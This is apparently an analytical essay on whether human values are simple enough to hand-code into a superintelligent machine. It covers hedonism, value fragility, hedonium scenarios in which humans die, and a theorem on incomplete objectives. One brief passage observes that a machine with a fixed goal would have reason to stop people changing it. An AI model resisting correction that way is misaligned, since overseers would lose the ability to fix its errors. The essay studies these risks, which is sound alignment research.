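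These questions threaten a hedonist's accuracy more than the simplicity of his theory. Suppose that ten of them are open and each has two possible answers. There are then 1,024 versions of hedonism, and a person who guessed would have less than one chance in a thousand of picking the version she would endorse. But once somebody has stated all the alternatives, it takes only ten bits to say which version is right. The theory could be short and still very hard to find. (Stating the alternatives may take far more than ten bits, since nobody has a precise definition of pleasure.)

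The commenter added that utilitarians had made little progress in sixty years towards a theory precise enough to give to a machine. Dai thought they had little reason to try until recently, and that brain science might help to identify pleasure and pain. He also asked whether a person with no intuition about one of these questions might be indifferent to the answer. That seems reasonable for some of the questions, but few people who care about happiness would be indifferent between a universe full of it and one full of machines that only store large numbers.

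### Arguments for happiness alone

Monists about value think that only one kind of thing is good in itself, while pluralists think that several kinds are. *Monism and Pluralism about Value* separates this dispute from the question of whether we have one basic duty or many, as in the Ten Commandments. A person could think happiness is the only good and still feel bound to keep a promise when breaking it would make people happier.

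Henry Sidgwick gave the classic case for hedonism in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He asked readers to consider knowledge, beauty or freedom apart from their effects on anyone's consciousness, and expected that on calm reflection they would not find these things desirable in themselves. He added that people ordinarily praise them roughly in proportion to the happiness they bring. He could also explain why people resist his conclusion, since we get many of our best pleasures only by wanting something else. A scholar who cared only about enjoying research, for example, would enjoy it less. Finally, he asked what could organise our conflicting aims into a system if happiness could not, though this is a problem only for people who think their aims ought to form one.

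Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), partly by debunking rival intuitions, which means explaining why people would hold them whether or not they were true. Evolution would have made our ancestors put their relatives first and return favours whatever the moral truth might be, so the feeling that we ought to do these things is poor evidence that we should. Equal concern for everyone's good brings no evolutionary advantage, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer think we reached it by reasoning. But equal concern for everyone's good leaves open what that good consists of, so an impartial person could want everyone to have friendship and knowledge as well as pleasure.

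An article on the economics website Econlib applies the debunking argument to happiness itself. We also evolved to fear death and suffering, and to care about the happiness of the people around us. Unless we are nihilists, we have to reply that we have calmly considered this possible bias and still think happiness is good. But someone who thinks it wrong to kill an innocent man to save several others can give the same reply.

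Some hedonists answer that pleasure is a special case. Neil Sinhababu argues that we learn by introspection that pleasure is good, as we learn that a lemon tastes sour. He says the widespread disagreement over other moral beliefs shows that people form them unreliably. Introspection may well show that pleasure is good, but it can't show that nothing else is, so his argument for hedonism depends on discarding every other moral intuition. Pluralists can fairly reply that people disagree far less about whether friendship is worth having than about abortion or taxes.

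These arguments are about what is good, while the comparison with Dai's alien is about what people want. A debunker shows at most that an intuition is poor evidence of an independent moral truth. If there is no such truth, the fact that a desire evolved doesn't make it mistaken. Someone may still disown a desire because of its origin. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject that feeling if she learned it came from wanting to impress her friend Beatrice. Someone else could learn the same thing about herself and stay committed to the cause.

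### Loss and regret

W. D. Ross (1930) asked readers to compare two universes with equal amounts of virtue, vice, pleasure and pain. In one, the virtuous are happy and the vicious miserable. In the other, the reverse is true. Ross thought the first was clearly better and concluded that pleasure can't be all that matters. A hedonist can reply that we imagine the usual effects of rewarding cruelty even when told not to, much as many people misread the details of the experience machine.

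Fred Feldman suggested a different monist reply, in which a pleasure counts for more or less depending on whether the person deserves it. This keeps a single kind of good and matches Ross's judgment about the two universes, but the formula now has to include a whole theory of desert. Monism therefore need not be simple. The view that the only good is for people to get what they want is also monist, and applying it would require knowing everything people want.

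Isaiah Berlin argued that great goods such as liberty and equality conflict, so whichever we choose, we may lose something that nothing can make up for. Monists can answer that such choices are hard because we don't know which option would make people happier, and that what feels irreplaceable is often only slow to replace. Nobody can make a friend of thirty years in a month. But a widow would still grieve if somebody offered her an equally pleasant husband the next morning. Martha Nussbaum, writing about Plato, suggested that a person who saw all beauty as the same would not grieve as the widow does, or love as she did. So someone who reasoned her way to monism might find that she had no irreplaceable losses, but only because the reasoning had changed what she felt.

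Michael Stocker argued in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990) that monism makes some reasonable regrets unintelligible. If pleasure is all that matters to me and I choose the greater pleasure, the lesser one offered nothing that I didn't get. Yet a person who spends the afternoon discussing philosophy can sensibly regret not going to the beach. Thomas Hurka replied in 1996 that a monist may regret losing a distinct good even when it is the same kind of good as the one she gained. This is clearly right when the goods belong to different people. A doctor with one dose of painkiller should give it to the patient in greater pain and still regret that the other suffers. Hurka's reply is less convincing when both pleasures belong to the same person, unless she also cares about variety.

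If the pluralists win this argument, they show that people are not simple hedonists, but people could still be like the alien. The alien could regret every friendship he gave up for orgasmium and still think the exchange enormously worthwhile.

### Where does reflection end?

All the claims about what people would value on reflection assume that reflection leads somewhere in particular. Cousin_it realised during the exchange with Dai that it might not. He would begin by strengthening his safeguards against simplifying his values, and Dai would begin by weakening his own, so they could finish with very different values. Dai agreed. He was thinking of what Yudkowsky had called "renormalizing intuition", in which people use some of their intuitions to correct others. According to Yudkowsky's *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, there is nothing but intuition to argue from in morality.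 Dai thought that two people who start with different intuitions about how to correct intuitions could end far apart, even if they change their brains only by thinking.

An invented example shows how. Two people share the same 20 moral judgements, each of which says yes or no to some case. A theory with one principle agrees with 14 of the judgements, and a theory with eight principles agrees with 19. Each person scores a theory by

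number of judgements matched − λ × number of principles,

where λ is how much she cares about simplicity. The one-principle theory scores 14 − λ and the other 19 − 8λ, so the simpler theory wins if λ is above 5/7. A person with λ = 1 adopts it and one with λ = 0.5 adopts the pluralist theory.

Each then revises her judgements to fit the theory she has chosen. The monist's theory now matches all 20 of her judgements, and the eight-principle theory matches 15 at most. Even if she stopped caring about simplicity, she would have no reason to switch to the eight-principle theory. The pluralist also has no reason to switch, as long as her λ stays the same. Both are in reflective equilibrium with different theories, although they began with the same opinion about every case.

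One commenter doubted that a taste for simple values would survive careful thought, because the usual arguments for preferring simple theories apply to facts and not to values. Carlsmith likewise thinks simplicity may be a good guide in physics, if the truth there is often simple, but sees no obvious reason to use it where there is no independent truth to find. This is a good objection to someone who prefers simple values only because simple theories do well in science. It won't persuade someone who just likes her values simple, and she isn't making a factual mistake.

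Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of her would value. The view is easy to apply to a machine with "maximise paperclips" written into its code. We could make the machine cleverer and better informed while leaving that line alone, but we could also find out what it values just by reading the line. Dai's alien is similar, because Dai tells us his ranking. Carlsmith thinks that human beings have no such line, only a jumble of beliefs, desires and habits. Idealisation has to turn the jumble into something coherent, and no earlier fact about what the person values determines how.

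It seems natural to start by giving the person full information. Carlsmith supposes he might need a brain the size of a galaxy to hold all of it. He imagines this later self wanting to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The later self says the patterns probably aren't conscious, and warns that making happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this being has understood something precious or gone badly wrong.

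The order in which a person learns things may also matter. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. In another of his examples, people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come out convinced that such bliss is the highest good, even if they cared about other things before. Whether a person ends up a hedonist may therefore depend on whether her idealisation includes time in such a machine. Her earlier and later selves can each think the other is missing something.

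She could choose the procedure by her present standards, but those standards may conflict, and she would be judging everything else about herself by them while exempting them from judgement. Or she could use whatever procedure she would approve of afterwards. Almost any procedure passes that test, including brainwashing, since someone brainwashed into becoming a paperclip maximiser will be glad that it happened.

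Different procedures might still converge. Carlsmith leaves this open, but thinks hardly any of his plausible future selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, even if they didn't fully agree. Such partial agreement can rule out many futures. It is less likely to settle how a million friendships compare in value with a planet of bliss, a question on which people may have no settled preference to begin with. In a more recent comment on the EA Forum, Dai writes that we seem to need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy should proceed, to learn the right way to reflect on values. He wants an answer so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it.

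For now, the phrase "what human values really are" is incomplete, because it could refer to what people want now or to what they would want after a specified kind of reflection. The answer may also differ from person to person. "On reflection, people value only pleasure" could be true of Sidgwick and false of Ross without either man being mistaken about himself. Carlsmith concludes that we partly have to choose our values, and that we may decline to follow an idealised self whose values appal us. One of his readers added that people who are unsure of their values have most to gain from deferring to idealised reflection, while those with firm convictions could lose something they care about.

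Dai drew a narrower conclusion in 2011. He thought Yudkowsky intended his evolutionary argument to show that anybody who claimed to have simple values was objectively wrong, but that the argument failed. Without it, he suggested, defenders of complexity may only be able to say that, by their own values, such a person's plans would be bad.

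## If one value dominates, could a machine be given that value alone?

Dai suggested in 2010 that if only a few of our values scale, programmers might write just those few into a superintelligent machine by hand, and we would still get nearly everything we want. The machine would then not have to learn the rest of our values by studying people, a process that might go wrong in many ways. The best-known plan for having a machine learn human values is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, in which the machine works out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer.

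He offered this as something to investigate and hesitated to publish it. He thought that underestimating the complexity of human values was arguably the greater danger, and that people might use his argument as an excuse to cling to their "One Great Moral Principle". He guessed that few LessWrong readers would be tempted to do this.

In the 2011 discussion, a commenter doubted that it mattered whether our values are simple. He argued that as long as people don't know the answer, they have only a complicated state of knowledge about their values, and they would have to give a machine that state of knowledge. Dai replied that if our values might be simple, there is a chance of discovering them within a few decades and putting them directly into a machine. Dai still preferred to work on how to do philosophy well, but he thought the complexity of value wasn't enough to justify that preference.

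### The cost of leaving friendship out

The agent in the two-value example gets x/(1 + x) from spending x units of resources on friendship and 0.0001y from spending y units on happy beings. With a million units, she can get at most 100.98 in total. A machine that has only her second value spends everything on happy beings and gets her 100, about 1% less.

| Resources R | Best total | Happy beings only | Share lost |
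|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1.98 | 1 | about 50% |
| 100,000 | 10.98 | 10 | about 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 100.98 | 100 | about 1% |

In every row she loses the same amount, about 0.98, which is the value of her friendships minus the small value of spending 99 more units on happy beings. The loss looks small in the last row only because the total is larger. So before she gives the machine only the second value, she has to be confident that it will get the resources. Suppose it has a 1% chance of controlling a million units and will otherwise control 99. A machine with both values is then worth 1.99 to her on average and one with only the second is worth 1.01, so she loses about half.

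The machine would also take risks that she would refuse. Suppose she still has her 99 units, uses them all for friendship, and lets the machine decide whether to stake them on a bet that could win her a million. Those 99 units currently produce no happy beings, so by the machine's standard she has nothing to lose. It would accept the bet however small the chance of winning, whereas she should want at least a 1% chance. Dai's proposal therefore suits a machine that already has a galaxy much better than one that still has to acquire it.

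### Is it the right value, and does it add?

If her two values multiply, the machine that ignores friendship gets her zero instead of about 99.8. Dai therefore made an exception for values that multiply a scalable one.

Some human values seem to interact in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a person whose life goes as well as any life today except that she has chronic pain or severe depression. Her well-being may be closer to that of an average person than to that of someone with no such problem. If a civilisation's values multiply like this, achieving 90% of what is possible on each of ten values gives it only about 35% of the possible total.

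Someone can also be right that her concern for happiness scales and still give the machine the wrong goal. One critic of hedonism imagines a computer that simulates the joy of a man whose girlfriend has just agreed to marry him, and runs that moment on a loop. Producing pleasure this way may take far less computation than simulating the couple's earlier years together as well. A person who finds the loop worthless wanted happy lives. As long as nothing could feel pleasure without having a life, pleasure was a good proxy for happy lives, and she had no reason to notice the difference.

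Such a mistake can be much worse than leaving out friendship, especially if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, a few ways of arranging matter are far better than nearly all the others. If the machine makes something a tenth as good as what she really wanted, she gets 10 instead of 100, a loss of 90, compared with less than 1 for leaving out friendship.

### Writing down what pleasure is

Even if pleasure is the value that scales, somebody has to define it for the machine, and the objection from 2011 was that no utilitarian had come close. One theory is that all pleasant activities share a distinctive feeling, and another is that they share only a hedonic tone, an aspect that very different experiences can have in common. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers what these theories imply for language agents, AI systems that use a language model to pursue goals. On the first theory, hedonism implies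 that such agents have no well-being, and on the second it probably implies the same. *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* defends a third theory, that pleasure and pain are the two directions of a single dimension along which experiences vary. This would make experiences easier to compare, but a programmer would still need to know which physical systems have them.

Attempts to measure pleasure in machines are still at an early stage. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that claimed to find states in large language models with the same effects as pleasure and displeasure, whether or not the models are conscious. In one, Ren and colleagues gave 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if each model had taken part in them, and asked which conversation had made it happier or less sad. They also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7.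 Across 42 models, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.47, so a machine that maximised one might do badly on the other.

In another of the studies, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to 171 emotions. The main difference among these patterns had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. But the model used the same patterns to represent the emotions of its own character, the user and people in stories. A machine that defined pleasure as this activity could therefore maximize it by running vast numbers of computers that process stories about happy people.

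Williams concludes that the existing tests don't adequately separate pleasure from preferences, judgements of value or role-play. He adds a more basic difficulty, which is that pleasure has many causes and effects in humans, and nobody has settled which are essential to it and which are peculiar to us. Better experiments alone won't settle this, because researchers need some answer before they can say what their experiments measure.

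A machine that adds up pleasure must also be able to distinguish two minds from one mind made twice. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats this as the problem of which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, and leaves open that one model may host several minds of different kinds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal liability, describes a hypothetical AI agent that continues while its owners replace its underlying model, instructions and memory of the conversation. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that a single model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends, and he counts each friend when forecasting the number of digital minds. That is sensible for a forecast, but a machine that maximised this count could create billions of "minds" by giving one program more names.

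The size of the minds matters as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than its cost, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster than cost, a few giant minds are best. Suppose that a mind that costs c units has welfare cᵃ. A budget of B units pays for B/c such minds, whose total welfare is

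(B/c) × cᵃ = B × cᵃ⁻¹.

Suppose a mind's welfare is proportional to the resources it uses, raised to the power a. If a is 0.9, replacing each mind with a million minds that each use a millionth of the resources roughly quadruples total welfare, but if a is 1.1, the same change cuts it to about a quarter. Nobody knows what a is, or whether welfare follows such a formula at all. Two people who agree that only pleasure matters could therefore disagree about whether to fill the universe with minds simpler than an insect's or build a single mind the size of a galaxy.

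### Good for whom?

The alien's machine does almost exactly what he wants, but it would probably kill his neighbours. Nick Bostrom describes a similar future in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Häggström (2014) quotes at length in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. An AI that maximized pleasure would convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Running a human brain is not the most efficient way to do that, so "a likely consequence is that we all die".

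Dai's claim that a machine with a few values could secure almost all that *we* desire assumes that people share those values. But others might not share a person's scalable value. *Convergence and Compromise*, a sequel to Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay from the research organisation Forethought, points out that someone could coherently want ever more blissful copies of himself, or ever more shrines to his own image. A machine given only that value would be safe for him in Dai's sense but disastrous for everyone else. Even two classical utilitarians might each think the other's ideal universe nearly worthless, because they disagree about which experiences are best.

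How much people with different values need to fight depends on whether each person keeps gaining from more resources. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares struggles for power to economic exchange, in which both sides can do better by cooperating. Suppose one person cares only about friendship and gets utility x/(1 + x) from x units of resources, while another cares only about happy beings and gets 0.0001y from y units. If they fight over a million units and each has an even chance of taking everything, their expected utilities are about 0.5 and 50. If the first instead takes 99 units and leaves the rest to the second, they get 0.99 and 99.99, almost twice what each could expect from fighting.

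Suppose instead that the other side wants shrines, and values them at 0.0001 per unit without limit. A fight is worth 50 to each side, and so is an even split, so a deal saves them only the resources they would use up by fighting. Forethought expects this to be the usual result when the value each side sees keeps growing in proportion to resources, unless they can find something that serves both. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings who have both. Bargaining can also be dangerous, because someone who doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless others give him what he wants. So Dai's proposal is most dangerous to others when the people who build the machine have a scalable value that few others share and enough power not to need a deal.

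### Setting something aside

Bostrom suggested a compromise between hedonism and human survival. The machine would convert everything outside the Milky Way to produce pleasure, and leave the Milky Way to people and animals, who could flourish there for billions of years. Assuming 20 billion reachable galaxies, this would give up one part in 20 billion of the possible pleasure.

Häggström objected that a loss can be enormous even if it is a small fraction of the total. The Milky Way might hold 10²⁴ flourishing beings under Bostrom's plan and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones if the machine converted it too. What happens in other galaxies is the same either way, so he didn't see why it should excuse the choice. He compared this to excusing a murder because over seven billion other people are still alive. He admitted that he would be inclined to spare the Milky Way himself, but he denied that someone who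 did so could claim to place great weight on morality.

He is right that the fraction is the wrong measure, as the two-value example shows. If the agent with a million units reserves 99 of them for friendship, she loses 0.0099 in happy beings and gains 0.99 in friendship. If she reserves 10,000, only 1% of the total, she loses 1 and gains just under 1, so she would have done very slightly better with no reserve. The right size depends on how much her satiable values need. A hundred billion people could live wonderfully around one star, so a whole galaxy is probably far too much. But on Häggström's figures even a single star system would displace about 10³⁴ happy beings, and someone who counts every being equally would still find that monstrous. The reserve therefore makes sense for a person who has both kinds of value, but its small size can't justify it to a strict utilitarian.

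Shulman and Bostrom reach a similar plan from the opposite starting point. They consider digital minds that get far more well-being from resources than people do, so that a simple utilitarian would give them everything. They compare giving all resources to people, giving all to such minds, and giving the minds 99.99% and people the rest. The third option is 99.99% as good as possible to a total utilitarian, and they think it may be over 90% as good as possible by ordinary human standards, because the human share would still be vastly larger than everything people have now. They also recommend it as insurance for anyone unsure which moral view is right. In the two-value example, 0.01% of a million units is 100, one more than the agent would choose for herself.

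Surprisingly, a reserve can also rescue values that multiply.

| Plan for 1,000,000 units | Values add | Totals multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Best division | 100.98 | 99.80 |
| Everything to happy beings | 100 | 0 |
| 99 units reserved for friendship | 100.98 | 98.99 |

The last column assumes that the total amount of friendship multiplies the total number of happy beings, wherever each is, so a small reserve of friendship gives value to all the bliss outside it. It is hard to believe that real people value friendship this way. Someone who thinks that pleasure without friends is worthless presumably means that each person needs their own friends. On that view, the reserve does nothing for the friendless minds in the other galaxies, and only the reserve itself, a hundredth of one per cent of the whole, is worth anything. The reserve makes up for leaving out a value that people want in their own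 lives, but not one that they think belongs in every life the machine creates.

The reserve also has the advantage, for Dai's purposes, that nobody has to define friendship or beauty. The people in the reserve can run it themselves, and the machine only has to leave them alone. Dai suggested a method that might help when discussing a machine that makes cheeseburgers without doing harm. That machine's utility function could give negative value to anything consequential that crosses a geographical boundary, except the cheeseburger. A hedonist machine could have a similar boundary around the reserve, but somebody would have to define "consequential" well enough that a machine with nearly all the matter in the universe couldn't find a way around it.

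Shulman and Bostrom think a good division is easier to describe than to maintain. Faster and more capable minds would hugely outnumber people, and might seem to have a strong claim to the remaining 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. This raises the question of whether it is acceptable to design someone's preferences so that she consents, which most people would hesitate to do to a child.

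### Omission or error?

Dai asked how the loss from leaving values out compares with the loss to expect from mistakes in learning them. Let s be the probability that a value written by hand is the right one, correctly defined, and let q be the probability that a machine that learns all of a person's values learns them correctly. If failure is worth nothing either way, the agent with a million units should prefer the handwritten value when

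100s > 100.98q,

so it needs to be only about 1% more likely to succeed than the learning process. If there is also a 20% chance that her values multiply, in which case the handwritten value gets her nothing, it needs to be about 26% more likely to succeed.

In this comparison, the omission hardly matters, and the result depends almost entirely on s and q. The open questions about pleasure make s rather low. A person who is 95% sure of her answer to each of ten independent questions has only a 60% chance of being right about all of them. The commenter who listed such questions in 2011 concluded that even a convinced utilitarian should want a machine to work out what she would think after reflection. Such a utilitarian has reason to worry about a process that blends her values with everyone else's, but much less reason to refuse help in working out her own.

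The learning process may not do better. It has to answer the same questions about pleasure and copies if the person cares about them, so some errors would ruin both plans and give no reason to prefer either. Arbital adds a reason to expect q to be low. A machine that learns to reason about ordinary facts may find general methods that also work on a galactic scale, but if values have no simple core, getting them right in a few familiar cases doesn't guarantee getting them right at that scale. Others are more hopeful, and point out that the part of an AI system that scores its answers for how well they please people is often much smaller and easier to train than the rest. That is some evidence that machines can learn what people like in a conversation, but weak evidence that they can learn what people would want done with galaxies, just as the alien's neighbours could predict his weekends without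 being able to predict what he would do with a universe.

Treating every failure as worth nothing is also too generous, because a machine that misunderstood pleasure could create suffering on the same scale, which would be much worse than an empty universe. And a process that learns values gradually might give people a chance to notice a mistake, whereas a machine with one fixed goal would have a reason to stop them from changing it. Both considerations favour learning, though by an unknown amount, unless the handwritten value is very secure.

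To choose between the plans, a person would have to know how reliable the learning process is, whether the resources will be available, and what shape her own values have. She can know the shape without knowing all the content. For example, she may be quite sure that a limited amount of friendship would be enough for her, even if she could never define friendship for a programmer. But she also has to know whether a happy being in a distant galaxy needs friends, knowledge or a history of its own before she would care that it is happy. If it does, the value she hoped to write in one line includes most of Frankena's list.

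## What happens when an optimiser's objective leaves something out?

In the two-value example, the agent loses only about 1% of what she could have had if a machine with a million units of resources ignores her friendships. Yudkowsky thinks we can lose nearly everything by leaving out a single human value. He argued this in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, a year before Dai described the alien.

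### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value except this one. It finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.

Some invented numbers show how large the loss could be. Suppose the future has room for a million experiences. The best possible experience is worth 10, and a million others are worth 1 each. A machine that ignores boredom replays the best one a million times and scores the result at 10 million. But suppose each replay is worth half as much to a person as the one before. The whole future is then worth less than 20 to her, while a million different experiences would have been worth a million, so leaving out boredom has lost her more than 99.99% of the value.

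Yudkowsky gives two more examples. In one, a mind pursues the feeling of having made a discovery or found the perfect lover, but doesn't care whether it has done either. In the other, a machine makes real discoveries and nobody is conscious to enjoy them. (He admits he isn't sure this last case is possible.)

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligent machine would not find endless repetition pointless, because by its own values the future would be going very well. It also would not develop boredom just because exploring is useful. An efficient maximiser tries alternatives for as long as the information is worth the time and resources, then sticks with the best one it has found. The human wish for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

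People sometimes overstate his claim. He wrote that "not every single blow will shatter all value", but that more than one possible blow would. A LessWrong wiki summary, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] Value is Fragile*, changes this to "a lot of things that humans value". The alien doesn't clearly fit even the weaker claim, because orgasmium is the only value whose omission would be a large loss to him.

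The boredom example also depends on the person. If a millionth replay is worth as much to her as the first, the repetitive future is close to ideal. Dai thought he might discard boredom on reflection, and leaving boredom out of the objective would not harm someone who did.

### What counts as a small mistake?

In 2019 Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, questioned the claim that any small error in a description of human values would lose everything. She noticed that the usual examples leave some value out completely, which is the kind of mistake people make when they write a list by hand. Someone describing a human face in words might forget the nostrils, but a machine that has learned from photographs makes other kinds of mistakes, and the faces it draws mostly look like faces. Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples involve a rather special kind of small error.

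Suppose a programmer means to give orgasmium the alien's weight of 1,000,000. If the programmer writes 500,000 instead, the machine makes almost exactly the same universe. If the programmer adds a minus sign, the machine avoids making any orgasmium. Both mistakes are tiny on the page, so whether the alien's values are fragile depends on which mistakes are likely. Yudkowsky once suggested that if you had an exact description of worthwhile happiness in 1,000 bytes and began to mutate it, its value would fall off rapidly. That is plausible for random changes to a compact program, but a learning process doesn't make changes of that kind.

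The comparison with faces also has a weakness, because a machine that draws typical faces only imitates its examples, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest. In 2015, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a network trained on photographs would label with the most confidence. They found patterns and static that no human would recognise, which the network labelled as penguins, starfish and other familiar things with more than 99% confidence. The same network classified ordinary photographs well, but it made enormous errors on the images that the search found.

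Grace also questioned the usual premise of the argument for fragility, that a machine takes control once, with values nobody can ever change. If the machine is only one part of a world that people keep adjusting, she thought, the outcome depends on whether they can correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows.

### Other people's values

Yudkowsky argues that strong enough optimisation makes any slight difference in values disastrous. If he is right, Carlsmith points out, this applies to differences between people too. Several of Carlsmith's friends would happily fill the universe with repeated bliss, or let people live in experience machines. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If these friends would keep their opinions on reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standards they are as dangerous as an AI that maximises paperclips.

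Even people who seem to agree could want very different futures if they had unlimited power. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians (who care only about reducing suffering) often read the same books and give to the same charities, but the first would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty. Carlsmith imagines someone who trusts only himself, and then worries that reading a book or falling in love will change his values and ruin the future.

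He doesn't accept this conclusion, because he thinks a great many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips if they controlled it. He takes the conclusion's absurdity as a reason to re-examine the premises. People's values might converge on reflection, though he calls this a convenient assumption that nobody has defended. Their more selfish wants might also level off, which would leave most resources for values they are more likely to share. But he asks whether, if this makes people safe for one another, we could also build machines whose wants level off.

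Dai's alien is an extreme case of the same problem. His utility function differs from an ordinary person's by one term. The ordinary person's ideal universe contains no orgasmium, so it is worth at most 1 to him out of a possible 1,000,001. His ideal universe would be nearly worthless to her too. There can therefore be fragility between two agents with very little fragility within either of them. The alien can safely give his machine only his value for orgasmium, but not the values of a neighbour who has so far seemed just like him.

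### Five factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a simple model of how one flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. They score the future on several factors, which might be happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiply the scores together. Each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and no score affects the others. The average score stays at one half however many factors there are, but with n factors the average product is

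(1/2)ⁿ.

With five factors, that is about 0.03. A quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above 0.48. If we take 0.48 as the best that could realistically happen, about 1.6% of futures score at least half that.

This result depends heavily on multiplying the scores, and also on the scores being independent. But a civilisation wise enough to get freedom right may also be more likely to get diversity right. The second row of the table assumes the opposite extreme, that all five scores are always equal. The third row averages the scores instead of multiplying them, and the last row shows the alien, for whom a single score decides almost everything.

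| How the scores combine | Average future | One-in-a-thousand future | Share that get halfway to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of five independent scores | 0.03 | 0.48 | 1.6% |
| Product of five equal scores | 0.17 | 0.995 | 13% |
| Average of five independent scores | 0.50 | 0.87 | 69% |
| The alien | 0.50 | 0.999 | 50% |

The alien has far more than five values, yet his future isn't fragile, because his values are added together and one of them has nearly all the weight. The number of human values therefore can't be enough to make our future fragile. The model also needs the assumption that a very low score on one of them spoils the rest.

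Moorhouse and MacAskill support that assumption by arguing that a future full of happy, free clones seems to fall far short of the ideal, as does one full of happy, very diverse drones. They also note that individual wealth is distributed roughly as if it were the product of many causes. This is better evidence about how people get rich than about what makes a future good, because a cause can multiply the effects of other causes without being a value.

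The last row also overstates how well the alien would do. It assumes that the fraction of the universe made of orgasmium is as likely to be 0.9 as 0.1, but nearly every future in which nobody aims at orgasmium would contain none. A dominant value can also be a product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that total utilitarianism multiplies the size of the future by how well its inhabitants fare, so a vast civilisation of the wrong beings may be worth almost nothing. The alien's orgasmium has to be plentiful, conscious and intensely pleasant, and if any of these factors is zero, the future has only the worth that his human values give it.

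### When leaving something out must do harm

The models so far assume a particular formula for value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked more generally when an incomplete objective is bound to make things worse. They describe the world by L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. A cost C also rises with each attribute, and only states with C no greater than zero are possible. At this limit, getting more of one attribute means giving up some of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine's objective depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that objective as far as it can.

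In their first theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores is at its lowest possible level. If one of them weren't, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that does count, and score higher, so the state wouldn't be final. This resembles the machine that puts no resources into friendship, and as they say, the result may not even be bad for the person.

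A website that recommends content illustrates the model. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. She can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so the objective includes only those two.

Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and that nothing can fall below zero. At first the machine does a lot of good, because a small loss of diversity allows a large gain in revenue. When all four attributes reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the machine continues until diversity and well-being are at zero and the other two are at about 7.07. The total is then about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

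The second theorem gives conditions under which the harm can be arbitrarily large. The main condition is that, for any level of utility u, the possible states at least as good as u form a compact set, meaning here that any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the person below u, provided that some attribute it leaves out has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without the condition this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete objective.

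The agent in the two-value example lost so little because her friendships could not fall below zero. A machine that cares only about happy beings takes them to zero, and she loses 0.99. Now suppose that the machine can also turn friends into enemies, and that each unit of enmity frees a unit of resources for happy beings. By her standards, each trade adds 0.0001 and subtracts 1, and the machine keeps making it. If the machine starts with a million units of resources, 101 units of enmity are enough to bring her total below zero, which is worse than an empty universe. Happy beings still dominate in the sense that she wants nearly all spare resources to go to them, but giving the machine that value alone would now be a disaster.

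Her dominant value protects her if neglect is the worst that can happen to her other values, or if the exchange stays favourable however far they fall. Someone who valued a unit of orgasmium a million times as much as a unit of friendship, at any scale, would gain from every unit the machine took from her friendships, even far below zero. For her, the set of good states extends without limit, so the theorem's main condition fails. The agent with the tiny constant of 0.0001 has no such protection. A machine that counts happiness and ignores suffering might harm her in this way if miserable workers were cheaper than contented ones.

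One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the machine to keep every attribute it ignores at its present level, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. The reserve for friendship works this way. In the website example, though, the remedy achieves nothing, because diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement can't rise unless diversity or well-being falls. It is also hard to make a machine hold constant a long list of attributes that nobody has written down.

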